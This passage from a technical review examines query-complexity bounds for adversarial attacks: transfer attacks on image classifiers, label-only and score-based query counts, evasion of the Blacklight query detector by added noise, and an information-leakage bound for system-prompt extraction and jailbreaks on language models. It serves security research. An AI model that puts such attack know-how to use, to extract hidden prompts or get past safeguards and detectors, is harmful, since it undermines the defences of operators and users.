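Neither figure holds for the published network in 500 dimensions. The risk must be at least about 1.2 per cent before the geometry of caps guarantees that moves of length 0.1 can reach errors from a fifth of all inputs. At that risk, the formula gives at most one query. For the argument to apply at a risk of 10^−20, the inputs would need about 13,500 dimensions.

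The assumption about the constant C is a larger problem. Głuch and Urbanke consider it consistent with the experiments of Gilmer and colleagues, but the error formula from the same work contradicts it. In the earlier example of such a network, with coefficients spread around 0.796, pushing an inner input straight outwards to radius 1.1 brings it very close to the boundary.

On the inner sphere, the network errs if the weighted average of its coefficients exceeds 1. At radius r, the threshold is 1/r². For r = 1.1, the error probability is about 4 per cent, compared with 10^−20 on the inner sphere, so C is about 4 × 10^18. With C this large, Theorem 4 would guarantee only three queries even if η were 1.

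The assumption about the spread of the risk is also very strong. For δ = 10^−20, it allows at most one training run in 10^20 to end with more than twice the expected risk. This problem is easier to fix, because one can apply the proof only to the training sets on which training succeeds.

### Errors that different networks share

Because only the training set is secret, an attacker can draw its own training sets, train many copies of the classifier, and choose for each input the move that fools the most copies. This is the best zero-query attack, and its average success is V. Practical transfer attacks are versions of it that use less computation, so their success rates are lower bounds on V. If such an attack succeeds on more than half of all inputs for nearly every training set, the query complexity at α = 1/2 is zero, because no white-box attack can succeed on more than 100 per cent of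 inputs, and the transfer attack therefore achieves more than half of the best white-box success rate.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared more than 100 transfer attacks under the same conditions. They used 1,000 images in the style of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and let the attacker change each colour value by up to 16/255 of its range. In most of the tests, the attacker crafted the images on a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, and had no contact with the victim. The following table gives the percentage of altered images that each victim mislabelled:

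| Victim | I-FGSM | MEF | OPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 36.5 | 95.3 | 98.8 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 33.6 | 94.1 | 98.6 |
| Inception-v3 | 17.7 | 91.4 | 98.7 |
| ViT | 7.5 | 68.4 | 90.6 |
| PiT | 11.7 | 80.8 | 95.3 |
| Visformer | 14.4 | 88.7 | 97.1 |
| Swin | 15.7 | 88.3 | 96.3 |
| Adversarially trained network | 39.7 | 47.6 | 60.9 |
| Network with randomised smoothing | 26.2 | 41.2 | 69.4 |

I-FGSM, a basic attack, repeatedly changes the image in the direction that most increases the surrogate's loss. Its changes fit the surrogate too closely to transfer well to other networks. MEF searches for regions where the loss stays high under further small changes, and OPS optimises over many random transformations and perturbations. With OPS, at least 90 per cent of the altered images fooled each of the seven standard networks, including four transformers, whose architecture differs greatly from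 the ResNet-50's. If these rates are typical of networks trained on fresh data, V is about 0.9 or more and Theorem 4 gives no bound.

These success rates include images that the victim would have mislabelled without an attack. Including them is right for V, which covers errors of every kind, but it overstates the effect of the attack. Even the weakest attacks on the adversarially trained network had success rates close to 40 per cent, so most of those errors were probably ordinary mistakes. DRA, an attack that fine-tunes the surrogate before crafting the images, reached 70.8 per cent on the same network.

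Some of the attacks closely match the objects in the theorem. The LTP attack trains a generator that outputs a change for any image it receives, so the generator is a perturbation map. It fooled ViT on 53.5 per cent of images and VGG-16 on 99.8 per cent. Another attack, MBA, samples several versions of its surrogates from an approximate distribution over trained networks and attacks them together. This raised the success rate from 32.2 to 53.7 per cent on ViT and from 65.3 to 82.1 per cent on Swin, compared with a plain attack on the same four surrogates. An attacker can even use a universal perturbation, a single pattern that fools a network on most of the images it is added to.

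Results on medical images are similar. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports average transfer rates of 84.5 to 100 per cent for vision transformers across several datasets. For convolutional networks, the rates range from 52.8 per cent on CheXpert chest X-rays to 95.4 per cent on DermaMNIST skin images. White-box attacks on these two datasets succeeded 79.6 and 99.5 per cent of the time, respectively. Even in the weakest case, transfer attacks therefore reached about two thirds of the white-box success rate without any queries.

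Visible patches can transfer as well. In *Vision Transformers* (2025), patches designed for convolutional networks fooled four transformers at rates from 40 to more than 99 per cent, depending on how the transformers were pre-trained. The theorem doesn't apply to these results because it covers only moves of length ε, whereas a patch changes a small area strongly.

None of these experiments measures V exactly. The theorem averages over independent training sets for one learner. Networks in image benchmarks usually differ in architecture, which probably makes transfer harder than it would be for the theorem's attacker, and they often share training data, which probably makes it easier. The size of the moves also matters. A change of 16/255 in every colour value of a 224-by-224 image has a Euclidean length of about 24. Much smaller moves would transfer less often, but they would also lower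 the white-box optimum, so the bound would improve only if V fell faster than η.

### Where transfer is weak

Several recent experiments found much lower success rates. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) tested five earlier attacks that each combine several surrogates. On average, they succeeded on 19 to 33 per cent of images against nine transformers and on 21 to 42 per cent against eight convolutional networks. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization* (2025) tested two earlier attacks with the transformer ViT-B/16 as the surrogate. These attacks fooled other transformers on 21.5 to 66.3 per cent of images, but adversarially trained convolutional networks on only 7.5 to 16.1 per cent.

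How often an attack transfers between two models also depends on the direction. According to *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025), images crafted on Inception-v3 fool ViT-B/16 far less often than images crafted on ViT-B/16 fool Inception-v3. An attacker who knows the victim's architecture can avoid crafting images on a model that transfers poorly to it.

The lower bound on queries is small even when zero-query attacks have a low success rate. If a zero-query attack succeeds on 20 per cent of inputs, the improved form of Theorem 4 gives a lower bound of at most two queries. At 7.5 per cent, the bound is at most three. For a bound of ten queries, the zero-query success rate would have to be below 0.1 per cent, even if a white-box attack fooled the network on every input.

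Weak transfer also cannot show that V is small, because a better attack may exist. On the same ViT and with the same surrogate, I-FGSM succeeded on 7.5 per cent of images and OPS on 90.6 per cent. Wang and colleagues found that several newer attacks performed worse than an older one, VMI-FGSM, on the same test. Establishing condition 1 requires an upper limit on the success of every possible map, which a failed attack does not provide.

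The strongest evidence for weak transfer comes from targeted attacks, where the attacker wants a particular wrong label. Wang and colleagues tested nine such attacks that work by transforming the image. Against the adversarially trained and smoothed networks, eight succeeded on at most 0.2 per cent of images, but the ninth, OPS, succeeded on 45.2 and 36.3 per cent respectively. Networks may thus be less likely to give the same wrong label than to err on the same images, but a defender cannot rely on this.

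### Do accuracy and robustness conflict?

Głuch and Urbanke present Theorem 4 as a reply to a well-known claim that the two goals conflict. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, prove this for an artificial task. Each input has a label y, equally likely to be +1 or −1, and two kinds of features:

- One strong feature equals y with probability p, for instance 0.95, and −y otherwise.
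- Each of d weak features is normally distributed with mean s · y and standard deviation 1, where s is small.

With 10,000 weak features and s = 0.03, a single weak feature barely helps predict the label, but averaging them all gives the right label for 99.9 per cent of inputs. An attacker who may change each feature by 0.06 can shift all the weak features towards the wrong class. Their mean then becomes −0.03 · y, and the averaging classifier is right for only 0.1 per cent of inputs.

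Tsipras and colleagues proved that every classifier for this task with a risk of at most δ has an accuracy of at most δ · p/(1 − p) against an attacker who can change each feature by 2s. For p = 0.95, this limit is 19δ, so a classifier that is right for 99 per cent of ordinary inputs is right for at most 19 per cent under attack.

The limit follows from comparing the two classes. Let a be the classifier's error rate on inputs whose strong feature matches the label, and b its error rate on the rest. Then p · a + (1 − p) · b is at most δ. After the shift, an input of class +1 with a matching strong feature looks exactly like an unshifted input of class −1 with a mismatched one. The classifier wrongly labels the class −1 input +1 with probability b, so it labels the shifted input correctly with the same probability. By the same reasoning, it is right with probability a on the remaining inputs.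 Its accuracy under attack is therefore p · b + (1 − p) · a, which is at most δ · p/(1 − p) when p is at least 1/2.

A classifier that uses only the strong feature has an accuracy of 95 per cent with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues also show that the training method matters. In a similar setting, a standard support vector machine reaches more than 99 per cent accuracy without an attack and less than 1 per cent under attack, while training against the attacker produces the robust classifier.

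The attacker in this proof makes no queries, because the shift depends only on the label. It is one universal perturbation per class, and Tsipras and colleagues point out that it transfers between classifiers trained on independent samples. For any learner that reliably reaches 99 per cent accuracy, the shift causes errors on at least 81 per cent of inputs. The query complexity at α = 1/2 is therefore zero, so limiting queries doesn't prevent the attack.

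The two theorems are consistent because this task violates condition 1. Tsipras and colleagues compare the classifier's answer with the input's original label, and by that standard nearly every shifted input is an error for nearly every accurate classifier. Theorem 4 still gives no useful bound if the answer is compared with the most likely label at the shifted point instead. Shifts of this size also reach the boundary between the classes, where classifiers trained on different samples are about equally likely to give either answer, so the error probability is near 1/2.

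Głuch and Urbanke write that the tension disappears for "a rich class of learning algorithms" if the attacker has a query budget. This is correct for learners whose errors are unpredictable, but they do not show that any trained network belongs to that class. They also list the task of Tsipras and colleagues among those where a query limit might make a defence possible, but it can't do so for accurate classifiers on that task.

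Some of the same conflict appears in real data. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when training data were scarce, especially on MNIST. With more data, the benefit shrank, and eventually the adversarially trained networks became less accurate than ordinary ones. But accuracy and robustness are compatible on the concentric spheres, where Gilmer and colleagues argue that reducing the error rate is the only way to make adversarial examples much rarer.

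*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) attributes the conflict between accuracy and robustness to shortcuts, which are correlations that help on the training distribution but break when conditions change. It proposes relying on features that cause the label. The paper deals more with changes in the environment than with attackers, but shortcuts would also help explain why an attack on one network can work on another. Networks that learn the same shortcut from different samples are likely to fail on the same altered inputs.

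Some apparent conflicts between accuracy and security have a simpler cause. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) notes that if a perturbation changes more than half of a model's answers, a more accurate model can do worse under it. With two classes, changing a wrong answer makes it right, and a less accurate model has more wrong answers to correct. If a perturbation flips 80 per cent of answers, whether right or wrong, a model with 90 per cent accuracy ends up at 26 per cent, and one with 99 per cent accuracy at about 21 per cent. This effect applies to noise added to every input, whereas an attacker would leave alone the inputs that the model already mislabels.

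More training data can even weaken the secrecy that Theorem 4 depends on. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, as the sample grows, a standard learner approaches the same weights whichever sample it receives. The classifier becomes more accurate, but an attacker with its own sample can also predict it more closely.

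## Query counts against trained networks and language models

When transfer fails, an attacker has to query the target network. Most published tests, including those of Fu and colleagues, set a separate query budget for each correctly classified image. Researchers usually report the share of images attacked successfully and the average and median number of queries. *BlackboxBench* (2023) uses these measures in about 1,600 comparisons.

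### Standard networks that return only a label

One of the first label-only attacks needed about a million queries for a single image, according to *RoBIC* (2021). Later attacks needed tens of thousands and then thousands, and by 2021 two methods needed fewer than a thousand on ImageNet.

Jun Liu and colleagues report much lower counts in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*. They attacked a standard ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet images and allowed each colour value to change by at most 0.05 of its range (an ℓ∞ limit). The table gives the share of images on which their attack and three earlier ones succeeded:

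| Query limit per image | New attack | ADBA | RayS | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 55.0% | 22.5% | 16.5% | 6.0% |
| 100 | 66.0% | 49.5% | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| 500 | 92.0% | 87.5% | 70.5% | 20.5% |
| 1,000 | 97.5% | 93.5% | 89.5% | 20.5% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 21.0% |

With the highest limit, the new attack took 180 queries on average, and half the images took 39 or fewer. A large CLIP model, trained on images with captions, was harder to fool. On photographs from ObjectNet, the attack succeeded on 78.5 per cent of images within 1,000 queries and needed a limit of 40,000 to succeed on all of them. Against four commercial image-labelling services, it succeeded on 75 to 100 per cent of images, using about 20 queries on average.

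Attacks need more queries when the Euclidean length of the change must be small. In *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) attacked another CLIP model on 1,000 ImageNet images. They counted an attack as successful if the change was shorter than √(0.001·d), which is about 12 for a 224 by 224 pixel colour image. The ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 allows lengths up to 19 for an image of this size.

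Their attack succeeded on 16 per cent of images after 2,000 queries and on 31 per cent after 10,000. When the attacker could consult two substitute networks, these figures rose to 49 and 79 per cent. Consulting a substitute does not count as a query, so the version with substitutes is closer to Głuch and Urbanke's attacker, who can train any number of copies.

### Standard networks that return scores

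Dashtbani and colleagues put the difference between the two kinds of access at dozens of queries with scores and thousands without. Recent measurements on ResNet-50 show a smaller gap. Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2026), in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, tested score-based attacks on ImageNet with the same ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. They included the method that Ilyas and co-authors published in 2018, which estimates the direction of the most harmful change from many slightly altered copies of the image. Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of queries on successful images:

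| Attack | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method of Ilyas and co-authors, re-run | 98.4%, 1,388 | 99.8%, 1,044 | 99.9%, 729 |
| Consensus-based optimisation, coarse changes | 98.5%, 417 | 99.9%, 250 | 99.99%, 140 |
| Consensus-based optimisation, square patches | 98.8%, 227 | 100%, 96 | 100%, 40 |
| Square Attack, figures from its original publication | 99.7%, 197 | 100%, 73 | 100%, 31 |

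On ResNet-50, the best new score-based result is an average of 96 queries and a median of 10, compared with 180 and 39 for the label-only attack. Hiding the scores still increases the number of queries an attacker needs on this network, but only by a factor of about two to four.

Forcing a particular wrong label takes more queries than causing any error. On ResNet-50, the 2018 method's average rose from 1,044 to 5,931. On CIFAR-10, whose images are much smaller, it averaged 1,822 queries for a chosen label, and consensus-based optimisation averaged 494. Both succeeded on every image within 10,000 queries.

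### Adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training lowers an attack's success rate much more than it raises the average number of queries. Liu and colleagues tested two versions of their label-only attack on adversarially trained networks, with a limit of 1,000 queries. The better version succeeded on 22.5 per cent of CIFAR-10 images and 50.5 per cent of ImageNet images, and its successful ImageNet attacks took an average of 143 queries. Against the standard ResNet-50, the same version succeeded on 95.5 per cent of images and took an average of 127 queries.

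The two averages are close because they leave out failed attacks. If each failure counts as the full 1,000 queries, the averages become about 570 and 170.

More queries may not help much against an adversarially trained network. *RobustBlack* (2024) tested two black-box attacks with changes of up to 4/255 per colour value. The attacks succeeded on 81 and 90 per cent of images against a standard ResNet-50, but on only 2.6 and 5.2 per cent against an adversarially trained one, even with four times the query budget.

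Roith and colleagues used far more queries on an adversarially trained classifier for MNIST's handwritten digits, the subject of a public challenge. The attacker sees scores and may change each pixel by up to 0.3 of the brightness range. They spent up to a million queries per image, divided over five runs with limits from 10,000 to 400,000. An earlier test of the Square Attack had also used a million, in 50 runs of 20,000. The results were as follows:

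| Attack on the digit classifier | Access | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Guided Local Attack | white-box | 88.00% |
| Square Attack | scores | 88.25% |
| Consensus-based optimisation | scores | 88.53% |
| Projected gradient descent | white-box | 89.62% |

The two score-based attacks reached 98 and 96 per cent of the error rate of the best white-box attack in the comparison. So hiding the network's weights contributes little to the classifier's resistance to a million queries. Most of these digits withstand every known attack, including those that use the weights.

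### Why a measured count is only an upper bound

An attack that succeeds with 180 queries proves that 180 are enough for that image and network. A better attack may need far fewer, as the fall from a million queries to a few dozen shows. A measured count therefore cannot guarantee security, however many methods the researchers tried.

Mathematical guarantees for attacks can be even further from the number of queries actually needed. Liu and colleagues prove that random search eventually finds a direction partly aligned with the most harmful one. For a CIFAR-10 image, their formula gives about 1.5 × 10^13 random directions for a 50 per cent chance of even weak alignment (a cosine of 0.1). Practical attacks avoid testing this many directions because neighbouring pixels often need changes of the same sign, so the attacker can test groups of pixels together.

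Average query counts also depend on the query limit. Against ResNet-50, the new label-only attack needed 31 queries on average with a limit of 100, and 180 with a limit of 5,000. The average rises because the higher limit lets the attack succeed on harder images. In a sample of 200 images, success on every image shows only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the attack fails on fewer than 1.5 per cent of such images.

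### One image or the whole distribution

As with nearest neighbour on noisy labels, attacking one image can take far fewer queries than building a perturbation map. An attack that takes 180 queries per image would not contradict a proof that a map for ResNet-50 takes 1,000, because 1,000 queries would let this attacker alter only five or six images. Attacking 10,000 images one by one would take 1.8 million queries, and the attacker would still not know how to alter the next image.

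The 1.8 million queries are no evidence of a high query complexity either, since a good enough transfer attack brings it down to zero.

Most experiments attack a single trained network and report success as a share of images, not as a share of the white-box optimum. The two measures are almost equal for a standard network, because white-box attacks succeed on nearly every image, but they differ greatly for the digit classifier, where a success rate of 12 per cent is close to the best anyone has achieved.

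To enforce a query budget, a service must also recognise when many queries belong to one attack. A defence called Blacklight flags series of very similar images. When Liu and colleagues added random noise to their queries, Blacklight detected none of their attacks, which succeeded on 43 per cent of images within 100 queries.

### A bound from the information in each answer

A language model's reply can reveal much more than a single label, or nothing useful. *Bits Leaked per Query*, by Masahiro Kaneko and Timothy Baldwin, therefore measures the information leaked by each query instead of counting answers. The attacker wants to learn a hidden target T, such as the system prompt (the instructions a developer gives the model before a conversation starts). Each query returns a signal Z, which may include the answer's text, the logits and the model's written reasoning. The mutual information I(Z;T)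 is the average number of bits by which Z reduces the attacker's uncertainty about T.

Their bound on the number of queries q is

q ≥ log₂(1/κ) / I

where κ is the probability that the attacker fails (they write ε) and I is the most information that any one query yields. If each answer yields at most 0.1 bits, the formula requires 67 queries for a failure rate of 1 per cent and 100 queries for 0.1 per cent. Halving the leakage doubles both figures.

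The derivation has three steps:

1. Before the first query, the attacker's uncertainty about the target is its entropy H(T).
2. Each answer removes at most I bits on average, so q answers remove at most q · I.
3. Fano's inequality limits how much uncertainty can remain if the attacker is to identify the target with failure probability κ. The product q · I has to cover the rest.

The published proof takes log₂(1/κ) as the upper limit on the remaining uncertainty. This implies that q · I is at least H(T) − log₂(1/κ), where H(T) is the entropy of the target, but the proof omits H(T) and gives a lower bound of log₂(1/κ).

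### What the bound requires of the prior

The theorem is stated for any prior, meaning any probabilities the attacker assigns to the possible targets before the first query, but it fails for the simplest one, in which the target is equally likely to be "yes" or "no". Suppose each answer independently gives the right target 60 per cent of the time. Each answer then carries 0.029 bits of information, so the formula gives a minimum of 229 queries at κ = 0.01. But an attacker who asks 135 times and takes the majority answer is right in 99 per cent of cases. Kaneko and Baldwin's own attack for yes/no targets, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough, would need about 60 queries on average.

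Kaneko and Baldwin also give the standard form of Fano's inequality for K equally likely targets:

q ≥ ( (1 − κ) · log₂ K − 1 ) / I

This form supports the shorter formula only if K is large enough. At κ = 0.01 there must be at least about 211 equally likely targets, and at κ = 0.001 about 2,000. If some targets are more likely than others, the success probability of the best blind guess replaces 1/K, so that probability must be small. A long, unusual system prompt meets this condition, but a yes/no target does not, and the standard form gives no bound for it.

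Adaptive attackers cause another problem. Suppose a model hides a ten-bit password and a 100-bit message, answers yes/no questions about the password, and reveals the message to anyone who supplies the password. For an attacker who knows nothing yet, a guess at the password yields about 0.1 bits on average, and a yes/no question yields one bit. With I = 1, the standard form requires 108 queries to learn both secrets, but an attacker can learn the password with ten questions and then use it to get the message with an eleventh query.

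The second step of the derivation is correct only if I is the most information an answer can give, no matter what the attacker has already learned. In this example, that maximum is 100 bits. But the theorem's definition of I uses only the attacker's initial knowledge.

### Estimating the leakage

Nobody can calculate the mutual information for a real language model, so Kaneko and Baldwin estimated it. They trained a small network on top of RoBERTa, an existing text encoder, to score how well a signal and a success label fit together. They then used three standard formulas to turn these scores into lower bounds on the mutual information, and took the largest bound.

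The experiments covered GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1, three OLMo 2 models and two Llama 4 models, all released between mid-2024 and spring 2025. The attacks were meant to extract system prompts, obtain harmful answers (jailbreaks) or recover articles that a model had been trained to forget. Recovering a prompt or article counted as a success if the text had a similarity score of at least 0.80 with the original, and a jailbreak counted if an automatic safety classifier flagged the answer. The limit was 2,000 queries.

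If the query count is inversely proportional to leakage, plotting one against the other on logarithmic scales gives a line of slope −1. For attacks that adapted to the model's replies, the average slopes for the seven models lay between −1.03 and −0.97. For attacks that only reworded the same request, the slopes lay between −0.32 and 0.26. According to the text, no adaptive slope differed significantly from −1, although one test on DeepSeek-R1 gave a p-value of 0.039. One such value would be expected by chance among the roughly 20 tests.

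Attackers who saw only the answer needed about 1,000 queries. With logits they needed about 100, and with the model's written reasoning a few dozen. Making the output less random reduced the leakage and raised the query counts, following the same relationship. Kaneko and Baldwin call this rise exponential, but under their own law it is only proportional.

The experiments support the inverse relation better than they support the formula. The slope does not test the numerator log₂(1/κ), which only moves the line up or down. No adaptive attack fell below the predicted line, but the estimates tend to be too low, which places the line too high. A service that set its query limit by this line might therefore allow more queries than the true bound.

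The estimates also measure information about a different target from the one in the provable bound, namely whether an attempt succeeded. This information can never exceed one bit. Applying Fano's inequality to a hidden text requires the information about the text itself, and a reply that quotes half of a system prompt can carry hundreds of bits about it.

For jailbreaks, part of the inverse relation between leakage and query count may come from the experimental set-up. The classifier derives the success label from the model's reply, so the leakage is limited mainly by how uncertain success is beforehand. If one query in 100 succeeds, that uncertainty is 0.081 bits and the first success takes 100 queries on average. If one in 1,000 succeeds, the uncertainty is 0.011 bits and the first success takes 1,000 queries on average. The query count therefore rises tenfold while the information falls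 to about a seventh, even if the attacker learns nothing from the replies. The much flatter slopes for reworded requests suggest that the set-up does not fully explain the relation.

### Leakage compared with one bit per answer

Głuch and Urbanke's Theorem 1 counts every yes/no answer as one bit. Measuring how much information the answers leak gives a much higher bound when the attacker can predict most of them, as in the example of the ring of 1,024 places.

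Counting possible answers is almost useless for language models. A reply of 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take about 2^8,300 values. For a secret with 2^100 equally likely values, the version of Theorem 1 for answers with many values therefore guarantees only that an attacker needs at least one query. A leakage bound could guarantee far more queries, but it would require an upper limit on the information in each reply, whereas Kaneko and Baldwin's estimators provide lower limits.
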